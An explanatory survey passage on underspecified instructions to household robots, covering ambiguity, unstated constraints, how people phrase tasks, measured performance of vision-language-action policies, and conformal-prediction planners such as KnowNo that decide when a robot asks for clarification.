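# Underspecified instructions, clarifying questions and unstated constraints in embodied tasks

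## What an instruction to a robot leaves out

An underspecified instruction leaves out something the listener needs in order to do what the speaker wants. "Put the bowl in the microwave" is enough when there is only one bowl on the counter, but if there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, a robot has to work out which one the speaker meant, and the wrong choice may damage the microwave or start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this scene in *Robots That Ask For Help* to introduce a robot that asks its user which bowl to take. Other researchers want the robot to work out the answer from general knowledge about metal and microwaves, and some would build in a ban on heating metal, whatever the user says.

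The problem arises for any machine that takes instructions in ordinary language, but it is more serious for embodied agents, which are real or simulated robots that perceive a physical setting and act in it. A robot acting on a misunderstood instruction may do damage before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a user can ignore a misguided answer from a chatbot.

### Goals, and limits on the way to them

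Ren and colleagues treat the goal behind an instruction as a set, G, of acceptable states of the robot's surroundings, which the instruction only partly specifies. If the speaker meant the plastic bowl, G contains every state in which that bowl is inside the microwave, whether toward the back or the front. G doesn't specify how the robot gets there, which people also care about. A robot that carries soup over an open laptop without spilling ends in the same state as one that goes round the table, yet the laptop's owner may well object. An account of what the speaker wants therefore also needs C, a set of limits on the robot's whole path from its first movement to its last. The robot succeeds if its path ends in G and breaks none of the limits in C.

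An instruction is ambiguous when it fits two or more goals in the current scene. The two bowls give two candidates for G, and taking one away removes the ambiguity even though the wording stays the same.

Underspecification is broader than ambiguity, since an underspecified instruction is not always ambiguous. *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot holding a bottle of water in front of a table with scissors, a plate, some bell peppers and a cup. Someone says "pour me some water". The instruction doesn't say where to pour the water, which the robot needs to know, but the cup is the only sensible choice.

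An unstated constraint is a limit in C that the speaker expects the robot to respect but does not mention. Suppose the plastic bowl belongs to Anna, a flatmate who wants people to ask before they borrow her things. Nobody repeats this with every request. Because the household shares the expectation, it is also a norm.

A request is infeasible when no path that respects C leads to G. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robots hold back when they should, distinguishes several causes: the object is absent, the robot lacks the ability, or the instruction contradicts itself. For example, the kitchen may have no bowl, or a robot without a sense of smell may be asked to sniff the milk to check whether it is off.

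These conditions interact. In the running example, a robot that can apply the rule against microwaving metal has only one bowl left to choose, so the request is no longer ambiguous to it. Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on its wording, the scene and which constraints the robot can apply. If the plastic bowl isn't microwave-safe either, the same request becomes infeasible.

Published definitions of ambiguity differ. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) defines an instruction as ambiguous if missing or vague information forces the agent into "hazardous guesswork" or a request for clarification. The paper includes hazard in the definition to exclude harmless vagueness, but it also requires an unambiguous instruction to pick out a single object or a fixed set of objects. These criteria conflict when an instruction could refer to either of two identical plastic bowls, because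 the choice is harmless but the object is not unique. Defining the goal as a set of acceptable states, G, avoids the conflict. If either bowl will do, both outcomes belong to G and the robot needs no further information.

### What can be missing

The most familiar omission is the object, followed closely by the destination. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away", which names two objects but no place for them. Sometimes the missing information is about the past. One household request in *OntoPlan* (2026), a planning system for robots, is that after the guests have left, the robot return the coffee cups to where they originally were, which it can't learn by looking at the cups. Another is to bring the new juice that the household bought yesterday.

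The verb can be unclear too. "Deal with the cup", an example from *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, could mean standing it upright, moving it or throwing it away. Even when the action is clear, the robot may not know how to perform it. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, mentions that a task may leave open the speed of an action or where to put an object temporarily. A one-armed robot putting a bowl in the microwave has to set it down somewhere while it opens the door, and the speaker probably hasn't thought about where.

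A robot may also need to know whose preferences to follow, because the person who gives the instruction may not be the person who will eat from the bowl. *AmbiK* separates preferences from common sense and proposes that the robot wash vegetables by default, leaving a user who likes them unwashed responsible for saying so. That seems fair for vegetables, but it works less well where a household's ordinary practice differs from what the robot treats as normal, because the user does not know there is anything to mention.

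Instructions also leave out norms and safety limits. Anna's rule about borrowing is a norm. In a safety example from *AmbiK*, the robot has to choose a plate for heating buffalo wings, and any microwave-safe plate will do. *AmbiK* separates such cases from common sense because mistakes are more dangerous for people and for the robot. It also treats an obvious question as less objectionable when it concerns safety.

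Some of these omissions are easier for a robot to detect than others. A missing object or destination often leaves a detectable gap in the sentence. Chen and colleagues parse "pour me some water" into a frame with labelled slots, roughly *pour; what: water; where to: blank*, and the blank shows the robot what to look for. Xu and Wu likewise describe each step of a task by its action, object and destination. But verbs don't have slots for who owns a bowl or what happens to metal in a microwave. "Pick up the metal bowl and place it in the microwave" fills all three of Xu and Wu's slots, so a check for incomplete sentences will pass it even though it is a bad idea.

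### Why speakers leave things out

Cooperative speakers ordinarily leave much of this out. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed a Cooperative Principle, under which people contribute what the accepted purpose of an exchange requires at that stage. Under his two maxims of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, since extra information might merely waste time, but he noted that it can also mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. If a speaker said "put the plastic bowl in the microwave, and do not throw it", most listeners would wonder whether someone had thrown it before.

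Grice extended these expectations to physical help, which makes his account useful for household robots, since they are constantly in the helper's position. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt, and does not want an oven cloth while still mixing the ingredients, though the cloth may be welcome later. Grice also observed that expectations grow stronger and more specific once a passer-by stops to help and starts tinkering under the hood.

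Some requests do not name the act. *Indirect speech acts* (Searle, 1979) discusses sentences such as "I want you to do it", in which a speaker makes a request by making a statement. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) gives the example "This soup needs salt", said to get someone to pass the salt. For the hint to work, both people may have to know that they are having dinner, that the speaker has tried the soup and that the salt is close to the listener. Clark suggests that politeness is perhaps the main reason for making requests indirectly, since doing so can give the other person a way out, or appear to. Similarly, "my soup has gone cold" can be a request to put the bowl in the microwave, with both the action and the destination unsaid. The question "can you put the bowl in the microwave?" calls for the listener to move the bowl, not just to answer yes truthfully.

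Speakers also rely on what they share with their listeners. According to *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), a person who says "the dog that just barked" believes that the listener can single out the dog from that description together with their common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that the two hold mutually. Common ground can include a sound that both have just heard or a counter that both can see. Similarly, "the bowl" presupposes that one bowl stands out.

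When the presupposition fails, the listener can ask "Which one?", and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs regard such replies as an ordinary part of referring. They argue that speaker and listener try to minimise collaborative effort, which is the work both do from the first attempt at a description until it is accepted. A speaker who is short of time, or unsure what the listener will accept, may therefore use a description he believes is inadequate and work out the rest with the listener.

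This makes it harder for a robot to interpret an omission. Chen and colleagues start from the observation that people are more likely to omit what is obvious to the listener. If so, the omission is evidence that the missing detail is obvious, and the robot should assume the most probable option. But a speaker might also omit a detail because they expect the robot to ask about it, or because they never noticed the metal bowl and didn't know there was anything to specify. The wording is identical in all three cases, and much of the disagreement over whether a robot should ask or infer is about which case it should assume.

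### Why the gap is harder for a robot

A human helper has years of experience in kitchens, while a robot has only what its designers supplied and its training covered. The form this knowledge takes depends on the robot's design. In one common design, a planner, often a large language model, turns the instruction into a sequence of steps such as "put plastic bowl in microwave", and separate control software converts each step into movement. Language models supply a good deal of general knowledge, but Ren and colleagues warn that they also produce plausible but wrong plans with full confidence.

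A vision-language-action model, or VLA, does without the written plan. It is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions. Xu and Wu point out that the training commands for such models are mostly short and regular, with an action, an object and a destination. They illustrate the consequence with an imagined robot that has learned to pick up cups and move plates. It freezes at "Can you clear the table so I can work here?" and succeeds when the user tells it to put the white mug in the bin. (How often real speakers leave such details out, and what it costs the robot, is a matter of measurement.)

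Either design has to link words to particular objects, places and states that the robot can perceive or represent. Roboticists call this grounding. The term has an unrelated meaning in the study of conversation, where Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use it for the process of keeping people's common ground up to date.

Grounding determines which constraints a robot can follow, because a constraint can guide action only if the robot's internal record of the situation contains the variable that the constraint is about. In Chen and colleagues' system, the camera supplies a list of object labels and positions. Such a list might show two objects at different spots on the counter, both labeled "bowl". The planner's language model could correctly output the rule against metal in microwaves, but the rule would exclude neither bowl because nothing in the record is marked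 as metal.

More detailed records help with some constraints. The scene descriptions in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* include an object's size, its location and whether it exceeds the robot's weight limit, which is enough to turn down a request to lift something too heavy. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives a language model the precise names of the objects in view, and a name like "metal bowl" includes the material.

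Ownership is harder to detect than material. A robot with a good camera can often tell steel from plastic, but it can't see that a bowl belongs to Anna. Someone has to tell it, or it has to remember who uses what, or guess. Users in *OntoPlan* had to explain which bedroom was theirs for the same reason. A VLA adds another difficulty because it may not keep an explicit list of objects and their properties. Any information it has about the bowl's material is spread across the network's activations, and it is not obvious how to connect a rule written in words to them.

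### What the robot can do

A robot faced with two bowls has five options, which it can combine. One is to act on the most likely interpretation of the instruction. When the guess is right, this is the fastest option and avoids interrupting the user.

The robot can look for more evidence by moving its camera closer or checking which bowl has food in it. Looking helps it determine what an object contains or is made of, but rarely who owns it or what the user prefers.

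A robot can ask a clarifying question to find out which goal or constraint the user had in mind, but it is hard to know when to ask. Ren and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has more than one option, the robot asks the user. Another approach is to weigh the burden of interrupting against the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting.

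The robot can also act first and accept a correction, which is unprompted feedback the user gives afterwards. This is sensible for a bowl on the wrong shelf, which takes seconds to fix, but the correction comes too late for a metal bowl in a running microwave.

Finally, the robot can refuse. Derner's household agent has one action for asking the user and another for refusing, which takes a reason as its input. Refusal suits requests that the robot cannot carry out, and also requests that are still unsafe after the user has answered a question. In *CATWAY*, one of the scripted replies to the robot's question merely confirms the original instruction and tells the robot to go ahead. If the user confirms that the metal bowl is the one to heat, the robot knows the goal, but heating the bowl could still damage the microwave.

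## How people phrase tasks and what current robot policies recover

Whether a robot should ask, look or guess depends partly on how much people leave out and how much worse the robot does as a result. To measure both, Xu and Wu collected instructions from people who had watched a task, then wrote controlled variants of such instructions and gave them to three robot control systems.

### What people leave out as tasks grow

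The human part of the study used 15 simulated tabletop tasks, ranging from putting a banana in a bowl to sorting food by colour. Fifty students aged 20 to 27, with no background in robotics, watched a video of a robot arm completing each task. They worked out what the robot's user had wanted, then wrote what they would naturally say to ask another person for the same help. This produced 750 instructions.

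To compare an instruction with its task, Xu and Wu divide the task into events. In each event one object moves or changes state, and the event has three components: the action, the object and the destination (or final state). A task with K events therefore has 3K components. A component scores 0 if the instruction omits it, 1 if the listener needs the scene or the context to identify it, and 2 if the instruction names it directly. Two language models proposed the scores, and two people had to agree on them. The scores feed into three measures:

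- Semantic coverage is the number of components that score 1 or 2, divided by 3K.
- Groundedness is the number that score 2, divided by 3K. A low value means that the listener has more grounding left to do.
- Decomposition is the number of separate manipulations that the instruction picks out, divided by K.

The instruction "put the banana and the apple in the bowl on the left" requires two moves, so K is 2 and there are six components, an action, an object and a destination for each move. The sentence names the action and the object for both moves, which gives four scores of 2. "The bowl on the left" depends on the scene, so the destination scores 1 twice. Coverage is 6/6, or 1, and groundedness is 4/6, or 0.67. Decomposition is 1/2 because a single "put" covers both moves. If the speaker instead says "put the banana and the apple away", the instruction no longer gives a destination and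 coverage falls to 4/6, or 0.67.

The averages for the 750 instructions changed steeply with the number of events:

| Events in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

People used more words for longer tasks, but far fewer than a list of single commands would need. Even in the longest tasks, they mentioned about three quarters of the components but named only about a quarter directly. A decomposition of 0.21 means about one phrase for every five movements.

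How much people shortened an instruction also depended on whether the task had a simple rule or an obvious purpose. For tasks with neither, such as moving a banana and then a Rubik's cube, 63% of the instructions listed every move. For tasks with a simple rule, such as putting all the black items in the bin, only 12% listed every move, and 57% described the objects as a set. For tasks with an obvious purpose, such as tidying up toys, 55% stated the purpose or a preference instead of an action or a final state.

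The table therefore probably overstates the effect of length alone. The study's benchmark has only three multi-event tasks without a shortcut, and all three involve just the banana and the cube. Every task with three or more events could be summarised. Someone who wants five unrelated things put in five different places may well list them.

Xu and Wu asked participants to write instructions for a person, because people who address a robot may become more literal and procedural. That is reasonable for studying natural speech, but it doesn't show how people would talk to a household robot, especially one that had already misunderstood them a few times. The prompt also asked participants to infer what the user wanted before writing, which may have led them to state purposes. Since the imagined helper could not reply, we can't tell from the instructions why a writer left a detail out.

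Because the three measures count only actions, objects and destinations, they don't register unstated constraints.

### What missing information costs a policy

In robotics, a policy is the trained controller that chooses the robot's next movement from what it observes. Xu and Wu tested two VLAs, π0.5 and π0-FAST, and Cosmos3-Edge, a related model that predicts how the scene will develop while it chooses its actions. All three had completed their training on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations by real robot arms. Xu and Wu tested them on 120 simulated tabletop tasks that Yang, Dagli and colleagues designed for policies trained on real-world data (*RoboLab*, 2026). Each policy made 10 attempts at every combination of task and wording.

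The wordings varied along three dimensions. An instruction could state an action, an outcome ("the banana should be in the bowl") or an intent ("I need room on this table"). It could name objects and destinations directly, describe them in terms that depended on the scene, or omit them. It could list the moves one by one, group several under one verb, or describe the whole set at once. A language model wrote the variants, and they seem to have been natural enough. When another 20 participants tried to pick the human-written instruction from a matched pair, they succeeded 52.8% of the time, barely better than chance.

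The baseline instruction named every action, object and destination, in phrasing typical of the DROID commands. The results for π0.5, changing one thing at a time, were:

| Instruction | Success | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 38.0% | – |
| References depend on the scene | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| Outcome in place of the action | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Objects and destinations missing | 26.9% | 11.1 |
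| Intent only | 22.8% | 15.2 |

Grouping applies only to tasks with several events, where even the fully specified instruction succeeded in just 23.5% of attempts. Putting several moves under one verb cost π0.5 another 7.6 points, and describing them as a set cost 10.4. In proportion, the set description was about as damaging as stating only an intent, since each removed at least two fifths of the successes. (The comparison is slightly loose, because the baseline covers 56 tasks and the set descriptions only 50 of them.)

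The other two policies showed the same pattern. Xu and Wu estimated that each event left out of an instruction lowered performance by 4.4 to 5.2 points, depending on the policy. Each missing action, object or destination lowered it by 3.6 to 4.8 points, and each one that depended on the scene by 1.0 to 1.6. The policies are therefore fairly good at finding "the bowl on the left" but much worse at working out the steps in "put all the fruit in the bowl", which is how people tend to talk when they want several things done.

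The policies could not ask questions. Each received one instruction and acted until it succeeded or ran out of time. The experiment therefore compares partial instructions with full ones, which gives only a rough idea of how much an answer could help. If a question recovered the missing objects and destinations with no drawbacks, π0.5 would gain about 11 points on average and would still fail most of its attempts. Asking about a reference that the robot can resolve by looking would add less than 3 points, which may not justify the interruption.

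Yang and colleagues found a similar effect on the same tasks with their own wordings. In their tests, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts with the default instructions and 15.3% with vague ones. The benchmark also ranked four policies in the same order as a comparison on real robots. That is encouraging, but four policies are few, and a matching order does not show that vague instructions would lower success rates by the same number of points in a real kitchen. The tasks involve rigid objects on a table, with no cloth, cables or bags.

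Success on this benchmark also depends only on the final state (G in the earlier notation). In one successful attempt, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake. These errors don't lower the success rate, though most owners would count them against the robot.

### Failures that remain when nothing is missing

Even with complete instructions, the success rate was 38.0%, so missing information cannot explain many of the failures. Xu and Wu call part of this the execution gap, meaning that the robot's performance still depends on how and when it receives the commands. They measured the gap by changing only the delivery of the fully specified commands for the multi-event tasks.

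Giving the commands one at a time helped all three policies. π0-FAST rose from 8.2% to 19.5%, although the commands contained no new information. Returning the arm to its starting position between commands added another 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge. The objects stayed where the previous step had left them, so the reset added no information about the task either.

This is probably due to training, because DROID commands tend to be short and describe a single event, and an arm that has just put something down may be in a position from which the policy rarely started in its training data. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) audited several widely used VLA datasets and found that many rely on highly repetitive, template-like commands.

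Asking the user would not close this gap, because the user has nothing to add. A planner that split the task into single commands might close some of it. But the simulator in the experiment signalled when each step was complete, which a household robot would have to detect itself.

### Whether the words steer the robot

Xu and Wu also tested instructions that expressed only an intent and omitted the references, which left them with zero semantic coverage. π0.5 still succeeded in 18.8% of attempts, about half its success rate with complete instructions. The policy may have inferred the task from the intent, or the scene may have made the task easy to guess regardless of the instruction.

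In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by removing the instructions from tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark on which the models had already trained. Without instructions, π0.5's average success rate fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, so the picture alone was often enough to complete the task. The rate was only 10.2% on the group of tasks that share one scene, where the picture does not indicate which task to do.

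They then gave the models new, feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 did what the instruction asked in 13.2% of attempts and carried out the old training task in 60.9%. The arm seems to move toward the old target object. On one group of tasks, removing that object from the scene raised the average success rate of three models from 20.0% to 40.0%.

The same thing happened on a real arm with three identical white cups. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one for each of the others. The gripper touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when the instruction named the left cup and in 30% when it named the right. They deliberately unbalanced the training data to imitate how people usually collect robot data, so these figures probably don't carry over to a policy with broader training in the scene. Xu and Wu's π0.5 clearly responded to its instructions,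 since its success changed with the wording.

Their remedy is to run the policy twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Here a is the movement the robot makes, and the other two are the movements predicted without and with the words. When ω is 1, the formula returns the ordinary policy, and a larger value gives the words more weight. When ω was 1.5 and a separately trained model made the prediction without words, π0.5's success rate on the new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

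The answer to a clarifying question is useful only if it changes what the robot does. A user who replies "the plastic one" gains nothing if the arm goes to the metal bowl by default.

Evidence from inside the models suggests that the words do have some influence. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered LIBERO instructions and traced the effects through two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In one method, they ran a model on the altered instruction but replaced one layer's internal activity with that from a run on the original. If the swap changes the error in the predicted movement, that layer carries information that the movement depends on.

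GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 both reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "the right plate" instead of "the left plate". They reacted comparatively little to synonyms or to the names of objects that were not in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests the model may fail to detect infeasible requests. The details for π0.5 are less certain because the study made most of its measurements with a faster approximation, which did not agree with the full method on that model.

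Wulff and Cangelosi always measured error against the original demonstration. A model that correctly turned to the right plate and one whose movement was merely disrupted would both have registered as a change, so the study shows that language affects the movement but not that the model understood the language.

### Instructions about how to do the task

All of these tests concern which task the robot carries out. People also care how it does the task, and in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLAs respond to explicit instructions about that. They collected failed attempts by five models in simulation and reran each one from the same starting point. One rerun changed only the random seed. Another added a correction written by a separate model that had seen the failure, and a third added the same correction with its content reversed, so that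 "left" became "right".

For the three general-purpose models, plain retries fixed 28.2% of the failures, compared with 12.8% for corrections and 11.8% for reversed corrections. The retries had an advantage because the corrected runs reused the seed that had already failed. Comparing true corrections with reversed ones is more informative, and the content of the correction made almost no difference. Two models designed to follow instructions more closely did slightly better with true corrections than with reversed ones, but neither difference was statistically clear.

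Park and colleagues suspect that models can learn from their training data to treat an instruction as a label for the whole task, because a typical demonstration has only one instruction even though the arm approaches, grasps and carries in turn. They retrained the models with an extra sentence for each segment of the motion, then compared each model's path under a correction with its path under the opposite correction. The retrained models moved in the requested direction in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for models given the same amount of training on ordinary instructions. Chance is 50%.

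That near-chance figure does not necessarily contradict the strong reaction to directions that Wulff and Cangelosi found. The two studies used different models and data, and "the left plate" identifies an object, while "move further left" adjusts a movement. A model's internal reaction to a direction can also be strong but incorrect.

The retrained models performed poorly on harder requests. In one test, a transparent barrier, invisible to the camera, blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction was to approach from the other side. The five retrained models completed the task in 25 of 120 attempts, and in all 25 the gripper passed over the barrier. When the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp, only 35.3% of the successful attempts used that end, compared with the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect. The extra training sentences had mostly described directions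 of motion and rarely mentioned sides or parts of objects.

The barrier test is artificial, since a real camera can often see some trace of glass. Park and colleagues also used only one type of robot and short tasks. The test still resembles the constraints in C more closely than the other experiments do, because the robot has to reach the goal by a permitted route and can learn which route that is only from the words. A planner might correctly infer that the soup should not pass over the laptop and add this to the instruction, but the arm might still take the direct route.

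## Asking whenever the robot is not certain enough

A robot can ask its user about guesses it is unsure of, but it needs a way to tell which guesses are doubtful, and the user needs some control over how many mistakes the robot makes. Ren and colleagues built both into a planning system called KnowNo. The user chooses a success rate, such as 90%, and the robot asks only as often as it must to reach that rate.

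A language model's own confidence is a weak guide to when a robot should ask for help. A planner that is fully confident but wrong won't ask, and prompting it to report its doubts gives the owner no way to set the error rate. KnowNo calibrates the model's confidence scores against requests with known answers, much as someone might check a thermometer that reads too high against known temperatures. This needs no retraining and works even if the scores are poor.

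### From scores to a question

The language model proposes four different next steps from the instruction and a text description of the scene. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and prompts the model for the letter of the correct option. The model's probability for each letter is that option's score. Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When they scored sentences instead, the robot asked in 32% of cases rather than 18% in their easiest simulated setting, and in 100% rather than 79% in the setting where the options varied most in length.

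Calibration comes next. Someone collects N requests of the kind the robot will face and marks the correct option in each. The nonconformity score of a case is 1 minus the score that the model gave to the correct option, so a high value means that the model did badly. For a tolerated error rate ε, the threshold is

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of the N nonconformity scores,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new request, the prediction set C contains every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂. If C holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

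For the plastic and metal bowls, with 19 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest nonconformity score, since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps any option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If its confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one, it keeps both and asks which bowl to heat.

If an owner accepts a 30% error rate, the threshold becomes the 14th smallest score. If that score is 0.60, an option needs at least 0.40, so only the plastic bowl remains and the robot heats it without asking. At 50%, the threshold drops to the 10th smallest score, perhaps 0.40, and neither bowl reaches the required 0.60. The robot acts without asking only when exactly one option remains, so it asks the user again, but has no options to present.

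The lowest error rate that 19 cases can support is 5%. For any lower rate, the formula requires a 20th score, which does not exist, so no option is ruled out. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases.

The guarantee is that

P(the correct option is in C) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the new request and the 19 old ones all come independently from the same source, the new one's nonconformity score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 old scores is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90%, regardless of how good the language model is.

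The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that someone might have collected, but a household has only one. By the same theory, a set of 19 cases has about an 8% chance of giving a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the threshold slightly, so that the target holds with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set. Labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

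The guarantee on the robot's actions assumes that the user picks the right option whenever the set C contains it, and stops the robot when it doesn't. If the right option is "not listed", the user supplies the correct action. The robot then fails only when C lacks the right option, so its success rate is also at least 1 − ε.

### Tasks with several steps

A robot that is right 90% of the time at each of five steps completes about 59% of its tasks, if the errors are independent. The simple guarantee also doesn't apply to later steps, because what the robot sees at step three depends on what it did at steps one and two.

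KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences. A sequence's score is the lowest score the model gave to any of its correct steps. If the model gave 0.90 to opening the microwave, 0.55 to picking up the plastic bowl and 0.80 to closing the door, the sequence scores 0.55 and its nonconformity score is 0.45. KnowNo sets the threshold from these sequence scores, and the robot applies it at every step. When the lowest-scoring correct step meets the threshold, all the others do too, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

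The drawback is that one difficult step determines the score for the whole sequence. Longer tasks are more likely to include such a step, which tends to lower the threshold for every option and lead to more questions.

When a request has several right answers, such as when either Coke or Pepsi will do, KnowNo guarantees only that the set contains at least one of them. This guarantee is sensible if the user doesn't mind which they get, though the proof also requires the user to pick the acceptable option that the model ranked highest.

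### The results of 2023

In simulation, an arm moved coloured blocks and bowls in response to instructions with odd names ("receptacle" for a bowl), vague numbers ("a few blocks") or vague positions ("next to the green bowl"). With a target of 85% and 200 trials in each setting, KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than the alternatives did. The robot asked in 18% of cases with odd names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

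Ren and colleagues then ran three experiments on real robots, two of which compared KnowNo with other methods. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated user's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects, with a target of 85%. The main comparison method, Simple Set, uses the language model's raw scores and adds options, starting with the highest-scoring, until their total score passes a chosen threshold. They tuned that threshold so that both methods would plan equally well in simulation.

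| Experiment and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the number of completed sorting tasks and raised kitchen completions by 25 points. The robot also asked often, with at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. Questions were hard to avoid in that task because the instruction revealed the user's opinion of only 10 of the 28 foods.

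The third experiment used a two-armed robot, and neither arm could reach the whole table. All the instructions were ambiguous. For example, a user asked for a mango without saying which side of the table they were on. In 10 trials, the robot asked for help 9 times and succeeded 9 times.

These results came from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model of the time. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 on the kitchen requests, without the physical robot. It had a strong bias toward the letters D and E, but 87% of its plans were still correct because the system asked for help in 86% of cases. This supports the claim that the guarantee holds even with a bad model, but it also means that an owner can get the promised success rate from a robot that rarely acts without asking. A robot with a newer model would probably need to ask less often, so the help rates in the table are more useful for comparing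 methods than for predicting how often a robot would ask today.

### Needless questions and confident mistakes

A robot can score well on success and help rates while asking poor questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) give the example of a user who asks for a soda and a robot that offers Coke, Sprite or an apple. The case counts as a success because the options include the right answer, even though an apple doesn't fit the request.

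They proposed several other measures. The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot is uncertain. The overstep rate is the share of its confident decisions that are wrong or overconfident. The exact set rate is how often the prediction set contains exactly the valid options.

To fix this, they make the model reason about the ambiguity before it scores the options. A person first marks the valid options for 400 tasks, and a language model explains in writing why those options are valid. For a new instruction, the system retrieves the three most similar tasks and gives the model their explanations as examples. The model explains the new case in the same way, and can then name the valid options directly or supply scores for conformal prediction.

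With GPT-4 Turbo, 200 household requests (many of them involving safety) and a target of 85%, the results in percent were:

| Method | Success | Asked | Over-ask | Overstep | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

KnowNo asked a question on about half of the requests that needed none, and 35.3% of its confident decisions were bad. This overstep rate is consistent with its success rate of 84.5% because KnowNo was confident in only 22.5% of cases. The oversteps therefore amount to about 8% of all requests, which is within the 15% that the target allows.

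The remedy, the conformal version of introspective planning, was confident in 37% of cases and overstepped in 21.6% of those, which is again about 8% of all requests. It asked far fewer needless questions, but a household would see roughly as many confident mistakes as before, spread over more actions taken without asking.

The direct version did better on almost everything but has no guarantee. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave closing it to future work. The comparison is a little unfair to conformal prediction, since a system calibrated for 85% wouldn't be expected to reach 96.5%, and a higher target would have raised its success rate but led to more questions. Even so, an owner might reasonably prefer a robot with a better record on 200 test cases to one with a worse record and a guarantee. It is unclear how far that record would carry over to other kitchens. The tests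 also ran on a laptop and scored only the choice of plan, so they don't show how well a robot would carry out the plans.

The difference was largest on safety. On a separate set of 200 safety-critical requests, 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets included an unsafe option, compared with 6% for the direct version. In the running example, a robot making this mistake would ask "the plastic bowl or the metal one?" when it should have ruled out the metal bowl on its own. This seemingly cautious question offers a dangerous option to a user who may assume that the robot has checked that both are safe.

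### Doubts that the user can't settle

KnowNo's rule does not distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about how to do it. The set of options may contain two bowls because the instruction fits both, or two next steps because the language model is bad at planning. The robot asks in both cases because the set contains more than one option.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to teams of robots in a simulated home. Treating the team as one large robot quickly becomes impractical because the choices multiply. With 28 possible decisions per robot, two robots have 784 joint decisions and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹. The robots instead choose in turn, each using its own prediction set and taking the earlier choices into account. The system calibrates for the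 whole mission using the lowest score across all robots and steps.

With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, the teams planned 94.6% of missions correctly and needed help with 4.4% of decisions. At a target of 95%, the figures were 96.6% and 8.1%. These help rates are low partly because they are per decision. A mission with 30 decisions would average more than one question at the 90% target. The help rate depended on the model here too, and the much smaller Llama 2-7b needed help with 25% of decisions at the 90% target.

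For two robots, Wang and colleagues could compare turn-taking with the joint approach. With Llama 3-8b and a 90% target, turn-taking required help with 8% of decisions and the joint approach with 30%. Turn-taking took about 4 minutes to produce a plan, compared with 24 for the joint approach.

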